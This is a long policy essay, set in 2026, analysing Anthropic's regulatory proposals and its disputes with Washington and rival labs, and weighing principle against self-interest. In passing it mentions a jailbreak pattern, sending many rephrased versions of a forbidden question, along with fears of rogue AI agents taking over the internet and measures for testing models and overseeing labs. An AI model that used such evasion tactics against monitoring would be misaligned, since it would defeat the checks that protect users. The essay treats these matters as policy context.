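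The comparison holds in one respect that is awkward for Anthropic. Alsup allowed the company to learn from works but not to obtain them illegitimately, as it once had. By the same reasoning, the fake accounts and stolen credit cards used for distillation would be wrong, but the training would not necessarily be. Anthropic draws nearly the same line when it calls distillation legitimate but covert, fraudulent campaigns illicit.

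The comparison fails in other ways. The Chinese labs are building direct substitutes for Claude, whereas Claude is not a substitute for most of the books it learned from, although many authors fear that it will become one. That makes the labs' conduct look more like the ROSS case. But Westlaw's summaries had human authors, and American copyright generally protects only human work, so Anthropic may have no copyright in Claude's answers and would then have to rely on its contract terms or on laws against fraud. The national security argument also doesn't depend on Anthropic's record. If distillation helps the Chinese military, it does so whether or not Anthropic once pirated books, so the settlement weakens the company's claim to sympathy much more than its case for enforcement.

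### What Washington did

On 23 April Kratsios sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold the culprits accountable, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad, TechRadar reported. In July, American officials discussed it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

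Punishing distillation proved harder. When the Alibaba letter became public, Osmonbekov (2026) observed in Fortune that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table", but no listing had followed by mid-October. The September advisory gave advice to American companies but imposed no penalties on Chinese ones.

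Washington went further on chips, announcing new restrictions on 16 November, days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen. From 19 November, companies need a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese labs had been able to rent computing power abroad without importing any chips. The rule addresses one of the "workarounds" Amodei had complained about in July. Nvidia stands to lose sales to the affected data centres. Early in December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

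## How different were Anthropic's views on regulating AI?

In July, Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, along with chip controls and action on distillation. In Anthropic's post, he called mandatory testing "close to a consensus", and among the leading labs he was mostly right. By mid-July, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published plans for outside testing. Anthropic differed from them mainly over who could stop a release and whether states could keep their own AI laws.

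### The state laws

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell what form the danger would take. Detailed rules written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. The company therefore asked for transparency first, so that lawmakers could write better laws later with what they learned.

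Anthropic supported SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, and SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026. As Amodei describes them, these laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. The most extensive requirements in California's law apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company covered by that law could still release a model after publishing alarming test results, if its own published policy allowed it.

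### What Anthropic proposed in June

By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. He had concluded from Claude Mythos Preview that frontier models already threatened computer security, and he expected biological risks to follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted his call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". Anthropic (2026) published a detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, alongside his essay.

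The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to:

- test their models for four dangers (biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and the automation of AI research) and publish a summary of the results;
- publish a safety framework, certify every year that they follow it, and issue a risk report at least every six months;
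- report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it;
- regularly engage an independent evaluator, who could read the unredacted reports, examine the most capable models and publish a verdict;
- protect their weights and test their own security.

Anthropic worried that companies would look for lenient evaluators. It suggested that government agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random, at least in high-stakes cases.

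Anthropic offered lawmakers a range of options for letting an agency block models. The agency could act if a company skipped the required reports, used an evaluator that was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the company, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on sale. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court and to treat equally capable models alike, and forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk. The government's June order against Fable, which was not based on such a statute, shows why a developer might want those protections.

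Amodei compared the framework to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes it sound stricter than it is. The FAA must approve an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, but Anthropic's framework doesn't require approval before a model is released. A developer would publish its test results when it released a model, and the independent evaluator would review the most recent risk report, which might be months old. A new model could therefore go on sale before any outsider had published an opinion of it. In July Amodei asked for testing before release, which is closer to the FAA's approach.

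The July request also covered more companies, because the June thresholds would exempt a small company no matter how dangerous its model was. Anthropic recognised part of this problem and suggested adding a threshold based on capability as training became cheaper. The exemption protects startups from heavy compliance costs, but it is hard to justify for a small lab that publishes the weights of a very capable model.

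### What the other companies wanted

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans of Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 16 July. All three wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before the public got them, and all wanted some body to be able to limit access to the most dangerous ones. They chose different models for that body:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA.
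- Hassabis preferred something like FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. The industry would pay for it, and reviews would start as voluntary but could become a condition of selling a model.
- Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to get them to comply.

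The three men did not treat these positions as opposed. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised Hassabis's plan, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Meta had no comparable plan yet, although Axios had heard that Mark Zuckerberg was writing one. Axios thought Amodei wanted an agency that could block releases from its first day. His essay supports that reading, but Anthropic's framework allowed lawmakers to start with lighter regulation, so the company's position was closer to Hassabis's than it looked.

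The companies were further apart on preemption, the federal override of state laws. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

OpenAI published its own framework eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan specified the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds or assessors that the system would depend on. If Congress adopted such a plan as written, states could lose their laws before the federal replacement worked.

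In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, Anthropic opposed preemption of state AI laws unless Congress first passed a law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Even then, states would keep control of matters such as child safety and consumer protection. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that Congress was then discussing preempting state AI laws in exchange for online safety legislation.

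The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft House bill, illustrates that condition. According to LawAI, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said that Mythos's hacking abilities had helped to change her mind. The draft covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification, and would have restricted state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Many of its safety provisions came from existing state laws. Anthropic wanted considerably more than those laws required, so the draft probably did not meet the company's condition for giving them up.

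### Election money

On 12 February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic was giving $20 million to Public First, a group backing congressional candidates who supported AI safety rules. The main group on the other side, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year to elect supporters of lighter regulation. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give directly to candidates.

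Anthropic's gift was less than a sixth of that budget, but it came from one company, while Leading the Future had many donors. The group's early backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025 to support friendly candidates in state races.

This division was sharper than the one between the published plans. Altman and Amodei both called for independent testing in July, while Brockman and Anthropic funded opposing groups. Brockman's donations do not establish OpenAI's position, but they give some reason to doubt that everyone at the top of the company strongly wanted binding rules.

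### A "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, rejected the whole idea of a regulator. The argument began in August, when the investor Gavin Baker attacked Anthropic on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied at length on X, and Sacks answered that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Sacks predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. He thought frontier AI was too powerful to centralise. He also repeated his charge that Anthropic wanted rules only it could easily meet.

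Amodei answered that whether regulation favours large companies depends on what it contains. He said Anthropic tried to design rules that would slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, and pointed to the exemptions based on revenue and training costs. He also wanted rules that left room for open-weight models.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food and labour rules. Regulation is not the main reason the car industry is concentrated, and most people approve of licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles. China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Kahn added that America won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly.

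The restaurant comparison is not very good, because a city does not test each new dish before customers can order it. Aviation is closer to what Amodei proposed. It gives Sacks some support, because certifying a new airliner takes years and two companies make nearly all the large ones, but it also supports Amodei, because flying is extremely safe. Sacks's prediction about queues fits a system that requires approval before release, which Anthropic's June framework did not include. He was mainly attacking Amodei's own comparison with the FAA.

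### The petition of 28 July

"Pacing the Frontier" had already shown that many people at rival labs shared Anthropic's worry about speed. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A company could therefore support it and still sign the open-weights letter. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that "Pacing the Frontier" appeared only days after the same labs had championed openness.

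Only employees signed the petition, although Axios wrote that Anthropic had joined it. A copy of that day's list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison put the total at 1,324 a few days later. Besides Amodei and the chief scientists, the signatories included DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the petition with official statements, according to SmarterX. Those statements went further than tolerating a staff protest, but they committed neither company to anything.

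### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He had become convinced that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, and that work to prevent harm needed time to catch up. He warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months.

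He set out three kinds of action, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes:

- Frontier labs would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- The labs would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from the American and other democratic governments.
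- Democracies would negotiate with authoritarian states. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest deal. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still.

Amodei accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. That lead may not be long, judging by how closely Chinese open models trailed in hacking ability.

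*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that his rivals responded within nine hours. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. On this subject, Anthropic was now leading its main competitors rather than standing apart from them.

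Still, nobody had said how much slower development should be. Agreement was easiest on independent evaluators, and both Anthropic and OpenAI made arrangements with them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These arrangements help outsiders learn what the labs are doing but do not limit how fast the labs develop new models.

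The Trump administration was much less receptive than the rival labs. Four days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Bessent had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, people would know the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

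Others thought Amodei was asking for too much trust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial pressure was driving a race to the bottom, but he objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had also asked for government regulation, so the objection applies only to the part of his plan that relied on labs making arrangements among themselves before Congress acted. Those arrangements were still all they had in December.

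### The antitrust suit

Private coordination also carries a legal risk. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name for xAI) in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying users across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported their claim that the four companies had agreed, largely on 12 September, to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would give customers less for their subscriptions.

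American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but they may reach the same decision independently, so the plaintiffs need to prove an agreement. The public posts are weak evidence of one because they didn't specify a speed, a date or a model to delay. However, Amodei had openly invited his rivals to coordinate, and three of them had welcomed the idea the same day, which looks less like coincidence than most parallel decisions do.

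Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting. OpenAI was sued six days later. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

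The plaintiffs object to private deals among the companies, not to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could "kill us all" if for-profit companies controlled its safety through agreements among themselves. He and Karpf wanted different remedies, but both thought someone other than the labs should set the rules.

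### The bill Anthropic circulated in October

Several attempts to write such rules were under way in Congress. In September, Semafor reported that only one bill had a chance before 2027, the one being prepared by senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Anthropic was also circulating its own confidential bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Some of the critics usually agreed with the company, and they called its bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

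Three provisions of the bill caused most of the dispute. Evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

The first of these was not clearly a retreat, since in June Anthropic had only suggested exploring a licensing system. But without licences, it is more important to have some other check against companies choosing lenient evaluators.

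The second change was larger. The June framework also allowed the agency to go to court, but the agency could have acted on a "significant" risk or on a company's failure to get a proper evaluation. Under this bill, the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, which is much harder, particularly for a model that nobody has used yet. The FAA's system instead requires the manufacturer to show that an aircraft is safe. After the Fable shutdown, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, but it didn't need such a high standard of danger to achieve that.

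The override of state laws was the hardest part to reconcile with the company's earlier position. Anthropic had told Congress not to displace state laws without a federal law at least as strong as its June framework, and this bill was weaker on blocking. The company responded that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough." That may resolve the third complaint, depending on the new text, but it would not address the first two.

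About a week after the leak, Newsquawk relayed a report by Punchbowl, a news outlet covering Congress, that the three senators had been close to proposing their bill until disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold. Punchbowl relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether the company wanted a stronger or weaker bill. If the sources were right, Anthropic had enough influence to hold up a deal that included the Senate majority leader.

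### The proposals pending in December

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out five principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and pacing the frontier. These principles are far more demanding than the bill that leaked in October. Anthropic may have meant the bill as something Congress could pass soon and the essay as a longer-term aim, but the difference gave critics a reason to judge the company by its draft laws rather than its essays.

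By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals of their own, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Blocking a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Testing, published reports and independent evaluation | An agency could act on specific violations or a significant risk, possibly through a court | Override only by a law at least as strong, and narrowly |
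| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluation, with no licence for evaluators | Only if a court accepts that catastrophe is imminent | Would override some; Anthropic promised new wording |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Yes | Stronger ones survive |
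| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Yes | Stronger ones survive |

Schiff's bill is the closest to the FAA's system, and its provisions on approval before release go further than anything in Anthropic's June framework. The SAFE AI Act is closest to Amodei's autumn essays, since it would put evaluators inside the labs and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

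## Was it principle, self-interest or style that set Anthropic apart?

Principle best explains what Anthropic asked for and why it sometimes refused to give way. Commercial interest helps explain where it drew back, because the company was much less willing to make sacrifices that might drop it from the leading AI labs. The bitterness of the disputes had more to do with style and politics than with either.

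### The charge of regulatory capture

The commercial explanation predates the disputes of 2026. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules so that they protect an established company from competitors. Sacks also claimed that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

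Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a rebuttal, agreeing with Vice President JD Vance about maximising AI's helpful uses and minimising its harmful ones. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". His firm, Greylock, had invested in the company, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). His praise doesn't set Anthropic apart in any case, because he said in the same post that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were also trying to deploy AI safely.

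The charge returned in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker claimed that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn reported that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and that Sacks pointed out Amodei had not denied it himself. Amodei did write that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, but he said this was very different from leaving only one or a few companies in existence. Baker's story is hearsay, so the laws Anthropic supported are a better test of the charge.

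Anthropic was the only major lab to back California's SB 53, while lobbyists for Google, Meta and other companies wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws. If those laws protected large labs from startups, the other large labs should have wanted them too. SB 53's heaviest duties also fall on companies as large as Anthropic and spare nearly every startup.

The charge better fits Amodei's July proposal to test all sufficiently capable models, because testing could keep some of Anthropic's cheapest open competitors off the market. The bill Anthropic circulated in October suggests a more ordinary kind of self-interest. Its high standard for blocking a model would have helped every frontier lab, so it would have been a poor way to hold back rivals.

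### The founders and the Trust

The case that Anthropic acted on principle begins at OpenAI, where Amodei was research director and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, early versions of the technology behind ChatGPT. Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a long profile on a Chinese business site, recounts that GPT-2's abilities surprised him and that he asked his team to publish only a smaller version at first. After OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, some staff worried that business was displacing safety. Amodei raised these worries with Altman who, by Amodei's account, listened and agreed but did nothing more. At the end of 2020, Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left to start Anthropic.

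Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, just before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". Claude reached the public in March 2023, after OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had released their own chatbots. Amodei gave this account after the event, and nobody can know whether Claude would have had ChatGPT's success. Still, it is hard to see what the company gained commercially by waiting.

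Anthropic's choice of customers is less clear evidence of principle. Amodei says he preferred selling to businesses because consumer apps funded by advertising have to maximise the time people spend on them, and may encourage addiction. But Anthropic raised only $124 million in its first funding round, while OpenAI started with $1 billion in pledges and later had ChatGPT's users, so Anthropic might have avoided competing with it for consumers out of self-interest alone.

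Anthropic's legal structure gives its directors room to put the mission ahead of profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, the company has to balance its stockholders' returns, its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to maintain that balance. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and it holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which means the trustees serve a goal instead of particular beneficiaries. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

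Others can limit the Trust's power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. Since the share sale, the founders have held a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on most matters, though not on the directors the Trust elects. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thought the Trust looked well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

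The founders' control protects the mission only if the founders stay committed to it. Amodei owned about 2% of the company before the offering, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. At May's valuation, that stake was worth about $19 billion, so he had a very large financial interest in the company's success.

Corporate structure cannot explain why Anthropic behaved differently from OpenAI. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation with a controlling body meant to protect its mission, yet it signed both the Pentagon's contract and the open-weights letter.

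### What Amodei had already said

On 26 January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of powerful AI, which he thought might be only a year or two away. It described five risks to civilisation and argued for export controls and legal limits on AI surveillance, among other measures. Quartz quoted his view that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party, and called his remedies unglamorous: transparency laws, mandatory disclosure and gradual regulation meant to buy time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found these remedies more worth reading than the warnings.

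When critics accused Anthropic in July of attacking open models to protect its business, Amodei cited this essay as proof that he had always held his views. It does show that he held his position on China before Kimi K3 threatened Anthropic's prices. It is weaker evidence about the Pentagon, because when it was published the talks had been going on since the previous autumn and Hegseth had already signed his memorandum on "any lawful use". The two restrictions are better evidence there, since by Amodei's account Anthropic's Pentagon contracts had never allowed either use.

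An early date also doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because by January 2026 Anthropic had been selling closed models for nearly three years.

Some readers who took the dangers at least as seriously as Amodei did doubted that he was acting on them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz agreed with him about export controls but objected that he "essentially affirms his commitment to racing" because he expects others to go ahead regardless.

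### Positions that cost money

Conviction and profit often lead a company to the same choice, and an observer then learns very little about its motives. Choices are more informative when the two motives would lead to different ones. Suppose someone starts out thinking Anthropic is equally likely to be a sincere believer or a pure profit-seeker. If both would decline to endorse open weights nine times in ten, seeing Anthropic decline leaves the odds unchanged. But if a believer would refuse the Pentagon's ultimatum six times in ten and a profit-seeker only two times in ten, the refusal makes the believer three times as likely as the profit-seeker. These numbers are invented, and a real company can have both motives at once.

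| Position | What it cost Anthropic | How it might also help the business |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million, and the risk of losing military contractors as customers | Goodwill among staff and customers |
| Barring firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party | "Several hundred million dollars", by Amodei's estimate | Makes Claude harder for Chinese labs to copy |
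| Keeping Fable users' data for 30 days | Use by companies with strict privacy rules | Helps to catch abuse |
| Supporting state AI laws | Compliance work and the White House's anger | Little, since rival labs face the same rules |
| Testing open models before release | Testing its own models too | May keep strong free competitors off the market |
| Chip controls and action on distillation | Little | Slows Chinese competitors |

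The Pentagon contract was worth $100 million a year, roughly 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which Huxiu noted was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025. The designation was a much greater danger, because Hegseth had threatened to cut Anthropic off from his department's affiliates as well, and Amodei knew this when he refused. Months later, Anthropic was still warning investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended, and might lead customers to delay purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Michael said Anthropic was courting researchers and consumers who disliked Trump, but refusing was a very risky way to do that when an easier deal was available.

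**Chinese-owned customers.** Amodei said in February that Anthropic had given up this revenue against its "short-term interest". Doing so may still have served its long-term interest. Several Chinese labs were using Claude's answers to train competing models, so a company that cared only about profit might also have turned away some Chinese customers. Amodei did not say what period the figure covered.

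**Data retention** is the hardest position to explain as self-interest. Many large companies use Claude under agreements that Anthropic will store nothing they send. From 9 June, Anthropic made an exception for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and kept every prompt and answer for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may, for example, send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one works. Anthropic promised that staff would see a conversation only if it was flagged for serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and that it would log every viewing.

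Customers disliked the rule immediately. *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5 in their internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, though they could still use older Claude models. In August OpenAI took advantage of customers' dislike of the rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI also thought it needed to look for patterns across conversations, but said its new system could do so without access to sensitive customer data. Mowshowitz listed the retention rule among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter.

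Anthropic kept the rule for more than five months, then on 23 November began letting business customers store the prompts and answers on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). Competition probably contributed to the change. But if Anthropic can still find attacks under the new arrangement, it gave up little that mattered for safety.

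### Why the closed-model business is not enough

Bill Gurley, a partner at the investment firm Benchmark, gave the simplest commercial explanation for Anthropic's absence from the July letter. He wrote that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Sacks went further and predicted that Anthropic would not stop "until they kneecap open source". The Next Web called Anthropic's position coherent but "extremely convenient".

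OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and both signed the letter, so selling closed models can't by itself explain why Anthropic didn't. Gurley could reply that Anthropic had more to lose. Businesses supplied about 80% of its revenue in late 2025, and they were the customers most tempted by cheap Chinese models, while Google earns most of its money elsewhere and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of consumers. That difference is real, but it would explain a refusal only if signing would have done some harm, and the letter didn't commit its signers to anything.

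A purely commercial closed lab would therefore probably have signed, as its rivals did, and gone on lobbying in private. The only drawback would have been some embarrassment later, when opponents quoted the letter against its proposals for testing open models. OpenAI accepted that risk despite its own warnings about Chinese models. Anthropic's refusal brought it several days of abuse and protected no revenue. Commercial interest can explain why Amodei was comfortable with his opinion of open weights, but not why he declined to sign a letter he half agreed with, which conviction or stubbornness explains better.

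### Manner and politics

Axios listed "insistence on being right rather than liked" among the qualities that isolated Anthropic. Two events in February 2026 illustrated this. At a summit in New Delhi, India's prime minister had 13 technology leaders raise their joined hands on stage, but Amodei and Altman, standing side by side, each raised a fist instead. Anthropic also spent millions of dollars on Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, and Altman responded by calling Anthropic authoritarian.

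Anthropic's relations with the administration were bad before the Pentagon dispute became public. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and had criticised the administration's chip-export policy. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" allied with the left. Sacks denied singling Anthropic out. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, and said the company had cast itself "as a foe of the Trump administration".

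If manner and politics mattered, we would expect officials to treat Anthropic worse than a friendlier company that asked for something similar. That is roughly what happened in March, when the Pentagon gave OpenAI a clause on purchased data days after refusing Anthropic's wording. In his leaked memo, Amodei partly blamed Anthropic's failure to flatter or fund the president. That explanation suited him because it left out Michael's reasonable objection to asking a supplier for exceptions.

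In September, Amodei proposed slowing the whole industry down, a more radical idea than anything in his July post. Altman and Musk endorsed it within hours, which suggests that his rivals could agree with him when he was not attacking them.

Style explains why these disputes became so heated much better than the issues themselves do. It does not explain why Anthropic alone backed SB 53, or why it wanted contract terms stricter than the law. The style may also come partly from conviction. Nolan reported that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and someone who believes that is likely to be hard to negotiate with about safeguards.

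### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The best evidence against the view that Anthropic acted on conviction comes from its own safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of danger. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in a passage PC Gamer quoted. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that the promise covered releasing models as well as developing them.

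Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards moved into the second category. The company replaced them with public goals that it would grade itself on, a risk report every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances.

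Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had appeared.
- **Little help from government.** The company had hoped that its thresholds would persuade other labs and governments to act together. Washington had become more interested in competitiveness.
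- **Safeguards out of reach.** One security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights, was "currently not possible", according to the research organisation RAND.

Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have gone against the policy's intent. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, it more bluntly cited "heightened competition".

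These reasons are serious, because if one careful lab stops and the others continue, less careful people may build the same dangerous models. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when competition makes pausing difficult. The company dropped the promise before it had to keep it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely considered this a broken commitment, and asked why any other lab should now make one.

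Two days later Amodei refused Hegseth's demand. Anthropic thus dropped one principle that could hurt its business and kept another in the same week. The most likely reason is that losing the Pentagon's contracts would be damaging, but a pause could have left Anthropic behind its rivals for good. This explanation isn't perfect, because Amodei could not be sure that the Pentagon's punishment would stay within bounds. But he could expect courts to limit it, whereas they could not have restored Anthropic's place at the frontier after a pause.

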